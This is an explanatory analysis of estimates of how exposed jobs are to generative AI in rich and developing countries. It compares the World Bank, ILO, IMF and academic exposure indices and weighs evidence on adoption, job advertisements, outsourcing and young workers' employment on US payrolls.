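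The distinction between internet access at home and at work matters less for drivers, stallholders and others who work for themselves. They use their own phones for work, so if they are online at all, they can use AI for work. Because self-employment is so common in poorer countries, home access is a better proxy for access at work there than it would be in a country of large employers.

Some tools don't require the user to have an internet connection. The World Bank describes one, Ask Viamo Anything, that answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so users don't need a smartphone or the ability to read. Another, Rori, teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. In a randomised trial in Ghana, it raised scores by about as much as a year of schooling, for roughly $5 per student. If such services spread, workers in some of the 66.9 million offline jobs could benefit before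 they get online, although phone calls are of little help with tasks such as spreadsheet work.

### Who is using AI so far

Internet access explains only part of the difference in use. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

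These percentages cover only people who are online. Among them, those in rich countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in the poorest ones, while the World Bank puts the difference in exposure at only about threefold. Something other than whether people are online must explain most of the gap. Likely reasons include weak or expensive connections, models that perform badly in local languages, and jobs that give people little reason to use a chatbot.

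The gap is wider when measured across the whole population. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, so 0.7% of internet users is less than 0.2% of the population. If nine in ten people in rich countries are online, use per person there is more than a hundred times as high as in low-income countries.

The estimates come from web traffic, so a person with several devices can count more than once, which probably inflates the figure for rich countries most. Traffic from China is badly undercounted, so the upper-middle-income figure is too low. The data also cover only one product and are more than a year and a half old, and use has surely grown since. Use in the poorest countries would have to grow very rapidly to close a gap this large.

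More encouragingly, developing countries had more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025. Most of the world's people live in these countries, so the share of them using these tools can still be low. ChatGPT also reached 3% of the population in developing countries only five months after it did so in rich ones, while the same gap for the internet was six years.

Firms have also adopted AI quickly but make limited use of it. In Kenya and Nigeria, fewer than 5% of formal firms with at least five workers used any AI in 2022. By 2025, about 40% did, the same as in the United States. But a firm can count as using AI if one employee has tried a chatbot. When the World Bank asked about particular uses in its 2026 survey of firms, it found larger differences between the United States and the average of the six developing countries covered.

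| Share of firms using | Size of firm | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| AI chatbots | 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| AI agents or automated processes | 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| AI agents or automated processes | 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

Even these figures overstate how well developing countries are doing, because none of the six countries is low-income. The survey also leaves out informal firms and those with fewer than five workers, where a large share of people in poorer countries work.

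Using AI does not guarantee a gain either. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, because their owners asked for specific advice and chose sensibly from the answers. Weaker businesses did worse, and their owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions that did not suit their business.

### The productivity projection

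Low adoption has a large effect on the World Bank's projection of productivity. The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. It allows economists to estimate the gain for a whole economy from the gains on single tasks, weighted by how much those tasks contribute to GDP. In simplified form:

productivity gain ≈ share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks done with AI × cost saving per task

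Two countries with the same exposure to AI can gain very different amounts from it if their firms use it at different rates. Suppose exposed tasks account for 20% of GDP in both countries and AI cuts the cost of a task by 30%. If firms in the first country use AI for 25% of those tasks, the gain is 1.5% of GDP (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30). If firms in the second use it for 5%, the gain is 0.3%.

Acemoglu estimated a small gain for the United States, 0.66% over ten years. Other economists have used the same approach with more optimistic assumptions and found larger gains. When the World Bank's team extended these estimates to 52 countries, the expected gains in advanced economies were more than double those in emerging and developing ones. Differences in adoption accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

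The World Bank also estimates how the gains would affect potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain without overheating. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises average annual growth by 2.4 percentage points in advanced economies, from 1.2% to 3.6%, and by 0.8 points in developing ones, from 4.1% to 4.9%. In the least optimistic scenario, advanced economies gain only 0.1 points. This range is too wide to rely much on any single estimate.

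The projection assumes that adoption and the mix of jobs stay as they are. If developing countries fully caught up in adoption, and this closed two thirds of the 1.6-point gap, their gain in the optimistic scenario would rise to about 1.9 points. This estimate is rough because the two-thirds share refers to productivity, not growth. Even with equal adoption, developing countries would probably gain somewhat less than rich ones because fewer of their jobs are exposed.

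### "More to gain" and "disruption without dividend"

Gill's claim in the foreword that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" is hard to reconcile with this projection and the warning in the background paper. The World Bank's case for optimism is that a new technology tends to help most where the skills it supplies are hardest to find, and that many people can reach a chatbot through a phone they already own.

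Gmyrek and colleagues accept that few jobs are at risk. They are concerned with which jobs those are and with timing. A firm whose clerks are already online can start automating soon, but a shop assistant without internet access can't use AI until somebody provides a connection. Governments in poor countries also have less money to support people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

Both arguments can be right, partly because they concern different benefits. One of the World Bank's main examples is a chatbot that gives Kenyan maize farmers advice on planting and pests. Farming has minimal exposure in the index, so the 16.2% excludes these farmers. It also excludes the patients and pupils who might get better care or teaching. The exposure figures leave out much of what the World Bank hopes for, so they can't be used to confirm or refute it. The productivity projection has a similar limitation,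 because it starts from tasks that people already do.

The main disagreement is about whether disruption will come first, and the survey of firms gives some reason to doubt that it will. Chatbots, which mostly assist people, are nearly as common in small firms in the six developing countries as in small American ones. Agents and automated processes, which are more likely to replace people, are three times as common in large American firms as in large firms in those countries. Early data on job advertisements also show smaller losses in developing countries than in rich ones. This evidence doesn't cover the poorest countries, where the connection gap is widest and the warning applies most.

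The World Bank reports that 3.4 billion people don't have mobile internet, although 3.1 billion of them live within range of a signal. It cites high cost as one reason they stay offline, so cheaper phones and data could bring many of them online without new networks. The benefits of AI will take longer to reach low-income countries, because fewer than half of people there have electricity.

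## How the estimate compares with earlier ones

In 2016, the World Bank ranked rich and poor countries the other way round. Its *World Development Report 2016* estimated that two thirds of jobs in developing countries could in principle be automated in the coming decades, compared with 50 to 60% in the United States and Europe. Ethiopia had the largest share in the report's country chart. In the 2026 background paper, Gmyrek and colleagues place Ethiopia among the least exposed countries, estimating that generative AI could affect at most 10% of jobs there.

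Ethiopia's workforce has not changed nearly enough in a decade to explain this. The scores that economists give to occupations have.

### Why the ranking reversed

The 2016 team took its scores from a study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, released in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. According to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), they asked machine-learning experts which of a sample of occupations computers could take over entirely, then trained a statistical model on the answers to predict the risk for the rest.

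The experts assumed that AI would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine cognitive work. Generative AI overturned that assumption. In *Implications of AI for work, employment and social dialogue*, Nurski (2025) describes a shift in what machines can automate, from routine manual and cognitive tasks to non-routine analytical, creative and interactive ones.

The World Bank's 2016 team calculated a national figure by weighting Frey and Osborne's probabilities by each occupation's share of employment, much as the 2026 calculation weights its exposure classes. The result is an average probability, so "two thirds of jobs" is not a count of jobs above some threshold. A country where every job had a 67% chance of automation would get the same figure as one where 67% of jobs were certain to be automated and the rest were safe.

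The two imaginary countries used earlier to explain the 2026 gap can also produce the 2016 result. Only the scores need to change.

| Occupation group | Older scores: probability of automation | Newer scores: jobs with automation exposure | Share of employment, rich country | Share of employment, poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| Sales, driving and management | 50% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
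| Farming and other manual work | 80% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| **Result, rich country** | **59%** | **13.5%** | | |
| **Result, poor country** | **67%** | **4.5%** | | |

These scores are invented to give results close to the published ones. They show that a ranking of countries can reverse even if nobody changes jobs.

The reversal also appears in pay. The ILO reports a correlation of −0.56 between Frey and Osborne's scores and wages, so lower-paid occupations tended to score higher. The correlation is +0.54 for an index of AI capabilities by Edward Felten and colleagues, and +0.28 for the ILO's own 2023 index.

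Clerks are an exception to the reversal. Frey and Osborne gave some of their highest scores to office and administrative support, and clerks still have the highest scores in the ILO–NASK index. Manual workers' scores have dropped far below those of clerks, and many professionals' scores have risen. The claim that clerks are at risk has therefore survived a complete change of view about what AI is good at, while the claims about accountants and software developers have not.

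The two World Bank reports also cover different technologies. Frey and Osborne considered all computer-controlled equipment, including robots, over a few decades. The 2026 figures are for generative AI alone, so they don't refute the old estimate for manual work, but they do contradict the old view of cognitive work. The 2016 team seems to have already doubted that view. It warned that computers might soon match people at translation, insurance underwriting and even medical diagnosis, but the scores it used did not reflect this.

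### What slow adoption did to the 2016 result

The two-thirds figure describes technical feasibility. In the same chart, the World Bank team showed an adjusted share for each country, which allowed for the time earlier technologies had taken to spread to poorer countries. Brookings' *Jobs and automation* (2017), a graphic about Africa, shows the two versions side by side. In most cases the adjustment makes jobs in developing countries look safer.

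The World Bank also expected delay because wages in developing countries were low and only about a third of urban jobs in a sample of these countries involved any digital technology. The team built an index of expected disruption that gave equal weight to the adjusted probability of automation and the use of digital technology at work. It concluded that advanced economies should expect more disruption than developing ones in the near future.

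The World Bank's practical conclusion has therefore changed less than its headline finding. In 2016, it estimated that more jobs were at risk in rich countries than in developing ones only after allowing for slower adoption in developing ones. Its 2026 estimate is higher for rich countries on technical feasibility alone, and allowing for adoption would probably widen the gap.

### Estimates for generative AI

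Economists began scoring jobs by their exposure to language models within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for tasks in O*NET, the American occupational database, without lowering the quality of the work. The share of workers counted as exposed depended heavily on the threshold. Around 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, but only about 19% could see at least half affected.

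The ILO published worldwide estimates later that year. Its researchers had GPT-4 score the tasks in ISCO-08 and labeled an occupation as having "automation potential" if nearly all its tasks scored highly. These occupations made up about 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones.

In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported much larger shares, with about 60% of jobs exposed in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The IMF's economists started from Felten's index and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median, so half of all occupations are exposed by definition. The 60% means that about 60% of workers in advanced economies are in the more exposed half of occupations. If AI improved and every score rose by the same amount, the percentage would not change.

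The IMF then adjusted for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to support workers rather than replace them. The measure is based on factors such as how serious mistakes would be, whether the job requires dealing with people face to face, and how much training it takes. Judges have high complementarity because few societies would leave verdicts to a machine, while clerks have low complementarity. Roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies had low complementarity. Those jobs made up about 30% of all jobs there, roughly twice the World Bank's 14.2%.

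The World Bank's numbers rely on the ILO–NASK index, which is based only on the tasks in a job, while the IMF also considers the setting in which people do the work. Even if AI could do most of a judge's work, the IMF would expect the judge to keep the job. Including the setting seems sensible, although it relies more on a guess about institutions than on facts about technology.

The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* summarises a study by Gabriel Demombynes, Jörg Langbein and Michael Weber of 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. They matched task-based exposure scores to workers in labour force surveys. Workers in low-income countries had much lower exposure than those in high-income countries, with middle-income countries in between. Poor access to electricity and the internet reduced exposure further. The largest group of workers,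 which included motor mechanics, had medium-low exposure.

The ILO's 2025 estimates use the same index as the World Bank's 2026 ones. The table sets all of these side by side.

| Estimate | Technology assumed | Task data | Countries | What the percentage counts | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Computers and robots, over decades | O*NET | United States | Jobs with a high probability of automation | 47% | – |
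| World Bank, 2016 | As above | Frey and Osborne's scores | Mostly developing | Average probability of automation | 50–60% | About 67% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Language models | O*NET | United States | Workers with at least half their tasks affected | 19% | – |
| ILO, 2023 | GPT-4 | ISCO-08 | Worldwide | Jobs with automation potential | 5.5% | 0.4% (low-income) |
| IMF, 2024 | AI in general | O*NET abilities | Worldwide | Jobs in the more exposed half of occupations | About 60% | About 40% (emerging), 26% (low-income) |
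| World Bank, 25 countries | AI in general | Scores from earlier research | 25 | Average exposure of workers | Higher | Lower |
| ILO, 2025 | Generative AI | ISCO-08 and Polish tasks | Worldwide | Jobs in gradients 1 to 4 | 34% | 25%, 20% and 11%, by falling income group |
| World Bank, 2026 | Generative AI | As above | 137 | Jobs in gradients 3 and 4 | 14.2% | 4.5% |

Estimates for rich countries published since 2023 range from 5.5% to about 60%, mostly because the teams counted different things. The ILO's 34% and the World Bank's 14.2% are based on the same scores, but the ILO's figure includes jobs that AI might only assist. The World Bank's equivalent figure is 32.9%.

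The estimates for low-income countries are less settled. The ILO's figure is 11%, while Gmyrek and colleagues report 15%, which is over a third higher. Both take their occupational scores from the same index, so the difference must come from the choice of countries, the employment data or the way the researchers combined them. For high-income countries, the two results differ by about one or two percentage points.

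### From 5.5% to 14.2%

The World Bank's 2026 estimate of the threat to jobs in rich countries is nearly three times the ILO's 2023 estimate. Both the scores and the cut-offs changed between the two studies, and the cut-offs seem to account for most of the rise.

The 2025 index replaced the three classes of 2023 with four gradients. Gradient 4 is defined much like the old automation class, by high scores that vary little across tasks. The World Bank's automation figure also includes gradient 3, where the average score is lower or the scores vary more. The 2023 rules would probably have put many gradient 3 occupations in "the big unknown", the class between automation and augmentation.

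No published figure shows what share of the 14.2% is in gradient 4, but two others allow an estimate. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reports that 3.3% of workers worldwide are in the highest category. Gmyrek and colleagues put roughly 8% of world employment in gradients 3 and 4 together. Gradient 4 is then about 41% of automation exposure worldwide. In Poland it is 36%. Applying both shares to rich countries gives:

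0.41 × 14.2% ≈ 5.8%

0.36 × 14.2% ≈ 5.1%

The 2023 figure of 5.5% falls between the two. This suggests that the World Bank would have reported a similar figure if it had counted only gradient 4.

The calculation is rough, partly because the 3.3% and the 8% come from different sets of countries. Rich countries also have many clerks, so gradient 4 could make up more of their automation exposure than it does worldwide. If it made up half of that exposure, it would cover 7.1% of their jobs. New scores and other changes would then explain 1.6 points of the 8.7-point rise, and the wider definition would still explain the other 7.1 points.

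The scores changed between the 2023 and 2025 versions of the index. The ILO notes that the 2023 version relied mainly on GPT-4, with little of the worker and expert input used in 2025. Clerical occupations stayed at the top, while some highly digital occupations moved up. These changes could raise or lower a national total, because rising scores in one occupation can offset falling scores in another. The ILO could easily test the effect by applying the 2023 cut-offs to the 2025 scores with the same employment data.

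The wider definition also affects the ratio between rich and poor countries. In 2023, automation potential was about 14 times as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones (5.5 ÷ 0.4). In the background paper, under 3% of jobs in low-income countries have automation exposure, so the ratio could now be as low as 5. The World Bank's "more than three times" is even smaller because it compares rich countries with all developing countries, including middle-income ones, which have many more offices. The 0.4% and 4.5% figures cover different groups of countries and use different definitions, so they don't show a tenfold increase.

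### How far the indices agree

In box 4.2 of its 2026 report, the World Bank compares the ILO–NASK index with its 2023 predecessor and with versions of the indices by Felten and by Eloundou. It describes the measures as highly correlated. The correlations with the 2025 index are:

| Earlier index | Correlation with the 2025 index | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2023 | 0.91 | GPT-4 scored ISCO-08 tasks |
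| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 version | 0.85 | GPT-4 scored O*NET tasks |
| Eloundou and colleagues, human version | 0.83 | People scored O*NET tasks |
| Felten and colleagues, language version | 0.78 | Ratings linked language AI to O*NET abilities |
| Felten and colleagues, image version | 0.65 | Ratings linked image AI to O*NET abilities |

The correlation falls as the methods become less alike. The highest, 0.91, is with an index from the same organisation, built on the same list of occupations and partly with the same AI model. Part of that agreement may come from the 2025 team comparing its predictions with the 2023 scores and correcting some of the largest differences by hand. The 0.78 correlation with Felten's language index is more informative, because Felten's team had people on a crowdsourcing site judge how AI applications relate to human abilities instead of asking a language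 model to rate tasks.

A correlation of 0.78 means that one index accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other (0.78 squared), which still leaves a lot of disagreement. For the image version, the share is 42%.

Correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If one index gave every occupation 0.1 more than another, the two would have a correlation of 1, but many more occupations would cross a threshold of 0.5. This is how the ILO's two indices can correlate at 0.91 while the headline share for rich countries rises from 5.5% to 14.2%. The box is good evidence that the indices rank occupations similarly, but it doesn't support any particular percentage.

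The World Bank's box leaves out Frey and Osborne's index and Michael Webb's well-known measure of the overlap between job tasks and the text of AI patents. The ILO groups both with the approaches that found high exposure in engineering or low-skilled manual work. Leaving them out is reasonable in a box about generative AI, but it makes researchers appear to agree more than they do.

In 2025, Laura Nurski and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, reviewed twelve indices. As Gmyrek and colleagues summarise it, risk scores varied widely with the occupational data, the measure of AI's capabilities and the method of linking the two. Studies of generative AI converged on clerical, professional and managerial work as the most exposed. But only two of the twelve studies, Eloundou's and the ILO's from 2023, have generative AI or language models in their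 titles, and both used scores from GPT-4. The review also found that most indices use American task data and few allow for differences in tasks between countries.

Indices that rank occupations similarly can still differ on which workers are most exposed. Nurski and Ruer (2024), in *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*, applied a task-based and an ability-based index to the same European survey. Both indices showed higher exposure in jobs held by women, younger workers and highly educated workers. The 25-country study also found higher exposure among women in richer countries, but it found that older workers in those countries were the most exposed, so a government deciding which age group to retrain would draw opposite conclusions from the two studies.

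### What agreement can prove

Two indices can agree because both are right or because both contain the same mistake. A simple model separates the possibilities. Suppose each score has three independent parts:

score = T + C + e

T is what AI can truly do in the occupation, C is an error that both indices share, and e is an error peculiar to one of them. If each index has a total variance of 1, the correlation between the two is:

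r = var(T) + var(C)

If the correlation between the two indices is 0.85, the true values could account for 0.85 of the variance in each index and shared error for none. Each index would then have a correlation of √0.85, or 0.92, with the true values. But the true values could also account for 0.50 of the variance and shared error for 0.35. The correlation between the indices would still be 0.85, but each index's correlation with the true values would be only √0.50, or 0.71. Comparing the indices with each other can't show which case is correct.

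Frey and Osborne's study shows that a shared error can be large. Their experts agreed that creative and analytical work was safe, and surveying more experts in 2013 would probably have given the same answer. Today's indices also share inputs. Felten's and Eloundou's both use O*NET, and GPT-4 helped to score tasks for Eloundou's and both of the ILO's. If GPT-4's scores overstate what AI can do with paperwork, all three of those indices could be too high for clerks. The human scores in Eloundou's study offer some reassurance because they correlate at 0.90 with GPT-4's, but the people and the model followed the same instructions.

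Indices built from different inputs provide better evidence. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, bases its exposure scores on 352 tests of AI performance, linked to 14 cognitive abilities and 108 work tasks. The researchers weight each test by how much attention it gets in the AI literature, so the scores follow research activity from 2008 to 2024 instead of estimates, by people or a model, of what AI could do. Heavy research on an ability doesn't prove that AI has mastered it, and people still have to judge which abilities each test measures and which tasks need them.

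Comparing scores with data from outside the indices is more convincing still. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) tests a new British index against what workers said about their use of AI in a 2023–24 survey. A one-standard-deviation rise in a job's score went with a 12-percentage-point rise in the probability that the worker used AI. Older indices added nothing statistically significant once the model included the new one. They may still be useful, because when several measures are closely correlated, a regression tends to attribute most of their shared explanatory power to the best of them. The test also counts any use of AI, including use that only assists the worker, so it can't confirm where automation begins.

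The five recent estimates provide much less evidence for the gap between rich and poor countries than five independent studies would. Most combine similar scores with overlapping employment statistics, and any index that rates office work as more exposed than farm work will show rich countries as more exposed. That rating is hard to fault for generative AI. A shared error could reverse the gap only if farmers and builders were in fact more exposed than clerks, which is implausible because chatbots can't do physical work such as laying bricks.

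The size of the gap is less certain, because it depends partly on occupations near the cutoff, such as accountants, who are far more common in rich countries. A small error shared by every index could put these occupations on the wrong side of the cutoff in every country, even though the indices would still agree with each other.

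## Whether job losses have followed exposure

By June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US payroll data showed no sign of economy-wide job losses from generative AI. Hiring has slowed in some exposed occupations, especially for young people, and the slowdown in job advertisements is clearer in rich countries than in developing ones. This fits the World Bank's finding that more jobs are at risk in rich countries, but it is much weaker evidence for a ratio of three to one, because the studies measure different things and cover the poorest countries badly.

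### From an exposed task to a lost job

A firm that could replace part of a clerk's work with AI still has to find it worthwhile. In simplified form, it saves money if:

c + k < s × w

Here c is the yearly cost of the software, k is the cost of adapting it and checking its output, s is the share of the clerk's work it does, and w is the clerk's yearly pay. Suppose AI can do half the work, and c and k total $5,000. A firm that pays a clerk $50,000 would save $25,000 in wages, so it should automate. A firm that pays $5,000 would save only $2,500, so it should not, even though both clerks have the same exposure score.

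The World Bank points out that automated cutting and sewing machines have existed for decades, yet clothing factories in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Vietnam seldom use them because local labour costs less.

Low wages probably protect clerks less, because software has become so cheap. According to the World Bank, the price of output from a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. Much of the remaining cost is people's time, which is also cheaper in poor countries. If the software costs $300 a year and checking its work takes a tenth of a clerk's time, the total is $5,300 in the rich country and $800 in the poor one, so both firms now save money by automating. Low wages still protect workers where a firm needs imported equipment or scarce, highly paid AI engineers.

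Even firms that would save money may not adopt AI soon, particularly in countries with poor connections and few skilled staff. And those that do adopt it may not cut jobs, because cheaper work can attract more customers. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by a, wages are the only cost, and the firm passes all its savings on to customers. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to price, the number of workers the firm needs is proportional to:

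a^(ε − 1)

The World Bank cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in which an AI assistant raised the output of customer support agents by 15%. If prices fell in proportion to such a gain, employment would fall by about 7% with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, rise by about 7% with an elasticity of 1.5, and stay the same with an elasticity of 1. Nobody knows the elasticity for most exposed services. It may well be higher in poor countries, where many small businesses go without an accountant or a lawyer because they can't afford one.

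AI also creates work. In the first half of 2025, the share of jobs requiring AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones, according to the World Bank. Developing countries therefore seem to be missing some of the gains as well as the losses. Much of the new work is in occupations that the exposure index rates as at risk or nearly so. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40% of the AI jobs advertised in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. Producing AI also involves data entry, the most exposed occupation. Data entry and data analysis together make up a larger share of that work in developing countries than in rich ones.

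The World Bank asked firms in the United States and six developing countries how AI would change their number of employees over three years, and the average answers were increases of 6 or 7%. These answers are useful evidence because managers make the hiring decisions, but they can't simply be added up to predict total employment. A firm that uses AI to win customers may grow while its competitors shrink, and few managers expect their own firm to shrink.

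### Job advertisements in 84 economies

The World Bank's most direct comparison of rich and developing countries uses job advertisements that the data company Lightcast collects online. The background paper for it, by Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu, covers 84 economies, 42 of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025.

Three of the four had already studied American advertisements. Liu, Wang and Yu, in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, compared occupations in which AI could easily substitute for workers with occupations in which it could not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

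effect = (change in vulnerable occupations) − (change in other occupations)

If advertisements fell by 10% in the vulnerable occupations and by 5% in the others, the estimated effect would be −5 percentage points. Subtracting the change in the other occupations removes the effect of anything that hits all occupations equally, such as a recession.

The cross-country study appears to use a similar design. Nayyar and colleagues list a control for task exposure in the study's preferred version, which affects how the result relates to the headline percentages. If the control works as intended, the researchers compare occupations that are about equally exposed but differ in how easily AI could replace the worker. They therefore test whether replaceable work has lost ground, not whether the occupations in gradients 3 and 4 have.

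The World Bank describes the effect as strong in high-income countries, but much smaller and not statistically significant in low- and middle-income ones. Even in high-income countries, the average fall in advertisements was at most 8%, because all the estimates and their 90% confidence intervals fit on a chart that runs from −8% to 1%.

An effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. Suppose the estimate were −4% in rich countries with a standard error of 1.5, and −1.5% in developing countries with a standard error of 1.2. Only the first would be significant. But if the two samples are independent, the test of whether they differ is:

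z = (4 − 1.5) / √(1.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.3

That is below the 1.64 needed at the 90% level, so these invented results would not show that the two groups differ. A test of this kind would make the published comparison more convincing.

Online advertisements are also an imperfect record of jobs. They list vacancies, so they miss layoffs, and they leave out nearly all informal work. In poor countries, they come disproportionately from large, modern firms, which are the most likely to adopt AI. If anything, the advertisements should overstate AI's effect on those countries' economies as a whole, which strengthens the finding that the effect is small.

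Generative AI may also have made job advertisements a less reliable sign of hiring, because it makes them easier to write. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that AI leads employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them. The number of advertisements could then stay steady while hiring falls.

Lightcast barely covers China, which leaves a large gap in the evidence here too. The World Bank cites a separate study of Chinese online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 that did find a loss of demand, concentrated in entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities. So although the average effect in developing countries is small, it may be much larger in places that resemble rich countries.

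### Growing sectors

Another World Bank chart seems at first to contradict the idea that exposure leads to job losses. The researchers sorted industries into four groups by AI exposure and measured how each group's share of employment changed over ten years. In both rich and developing countries, the least exposed group's share fell by about 4 percentage points, while the most exposed group's share rose by between 1 and 2.5 points.

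For each country, the team took the two most recent years with suitable data between 2012 and 2023, then scaled the change to a decade:

ten-year change = (later share − earlier share) × 10 / (years between them)

If finance grew from 3% to 4% of a country's employment between 2014 and 2019, for example, the chart would show a gain of 2 points. Nearly all of the period came before ChatGPT, so this calculation can hardly detect the chatbot's effects, and it can't detect them at all for a country whose latest data are from 2019.

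The chart mostly shows people leaving farms for services, as they have done for generations. It also groups workers by industry, whereas the exposure index scores occupations. If banks cut clerks but hired even more managers and sales staff, finance would still appear as a growing, highly exposed industry.

The result is a useful baseline because it shows that exposed industries were growing before generative AI. Researchers should therefore look for slower growth as well as an outright fall. If the most exposed group used to gain 2 points per decade and now gains none, AI could have prevented many office jobs from being created in a developing country, even if the existing number has not fallen.

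### Firms with foreign owners or customers

The World Bank compared three groups of firms in South Asia to see how each differed from the average: affiliates of foreign multinationals, suppliers with customers abroad, and local firms with neither a foreign parent nor foreign customers. The data run into 2025 and cover 196,202 firms that had advertised jobs before ChatGPT's release.

Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure was associated with an estimated 1.6% fall in job advertisements in South Asia after ChatGPT's release. This estimate doesn't measure the change in total hiring. The effect was larger among globally connected firms than among local ones.

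The World Bank also reports a much bigger figure for South Asia, a fall of about 20% in monthly job listings for the most exposed white-collar occupations in which AI can readily replace workers. Both figures can be right because most listings are for other work. If these occupations made up 8 percentage points more of one firm's listings than of another's, a 20% fall in them would reduce the first firm's total by an extra 1.6% (0.08 × 0.20). The average effect on firms can therefore be modest even if the loss is serious for graduates who wanted those jobs.

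The World Bank suggests that multinationals can easily move automated tasks between countries and that local firms have been slower to adopt AI. Both explanations are plausible, but firms with foreign owners or customers also depend more on foreign spending. US interest rates began rising in March 2022, and if American clients responded by postponing software projects, Indian suppliers would have advertised fewer programming jobs even without ChatGPT. The chart's notes list no adjustment for foreign demand.

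A stronger test would compare suppliers that did different work for the same foreign clients. If the clients' budgets were the problem, engineers and data clerks should both have suffered, whereas AI should have hurt the clerks more.

### When the adopter is in another country

The argument that slow adoption protects developing countries is weakest for outsourced work. Perlah could lose her job because the American bank whose calls she answers buys a voice agent in New York, even if no Philippine firm ever uses one. Unreliable electricity or a shortage of AI skills in the Philippines would not delay the bank's decision, and might even encourage it.

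A Philippine call centre worker's lower pay still gives her some protection. A bank that uses her call centre pays less than it would for the same service in Ohio, so it saves less by switching to AI. On cost alone, AI should replace the Ohio call centre first. But the jobs that companies have sent abroad tend to have written procedures and results that a manager can check from a distance, which also make work easier to automate.

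AI could also increase outsourcing. If it makes the American bank more productive, the bank may expand and need more support staff. Better machine translation could let workers in countries such as Senegal or Colombia serve customers whose languages they don't speak. According to the World Bank, cross-border digital services have grown rapidly, but nobody has yet shown that AI is a cause.

The studies the World Bank cites differ on whether AI creates more outsourced work, by raising productivity, than it displaces. Katherine Stapleton and Layla O'Kane found in 2021 that AI increased the offshoring of services by raising productivity. Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar found no measurable effect in a study of American services trade. Nehai Betai and Maggie Chen found that generative AI displaced work that clients outsource through online platforms.

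These results conflict less than they appear to. The 2021 study predates ChatGPT, so it covers older AI that was much worse at writing and conversation. Betai and Chen studied a part of the market where effects should appear early. A client who hires a freelance translator for one document can try a chatbot for the next, while a bank may have a years-long contract with a call centre. Losses on platforms could therefore be an early sign of what will happen to larger contracts, or they could be limited to small, self-contained jobs that don't require access to a company's systems or customers.

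The World Bank reports that many of Perlah's clients still prefer to speak to a person, which gives firms in the Philippines some reason to expect slower change. But this depends on customers' tastes and on the quality of voice agents, which is improving.

A large job loss in one industry can barely change national employment. If clients cut a tenth of the 1.3 million outsourcing jobs in the Philippines, the country would lose 130,000 jobs, or about 0.26% of its roughly 50 million. The loss would still matter because outsourcing is one of the few industries there that offer many young people office jobs with decent pay.

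Outsourcing also complicates comparisons between countries. When an American firm replaces a Philippine call centre with AI, the jobs are lost in the Philippines. If the firm hires two people in Texas to supervise the new system, employment in the United States rises. Rich countries would then appear in national statistics to be coping well with AI, partly because some of the jobs their firms cut were abroad.

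### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-documented effects come from the United States, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records from ADP, which pays workers on behalf of other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. Unlike job advertisements, these records show who has a job.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022. It also rose, by about 4%, in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The picture is different for people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline gap comes from dividing one by the other:

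0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) summarizes these findings.

Firms produced the gap by hiring fewer young people. Departure rates also fell, at least as much for young people in highly exposed work as for those with little exposure, so looking only for layoffs would have missed the change. A "white-collar bypass" in a developing country would probably also appear as reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

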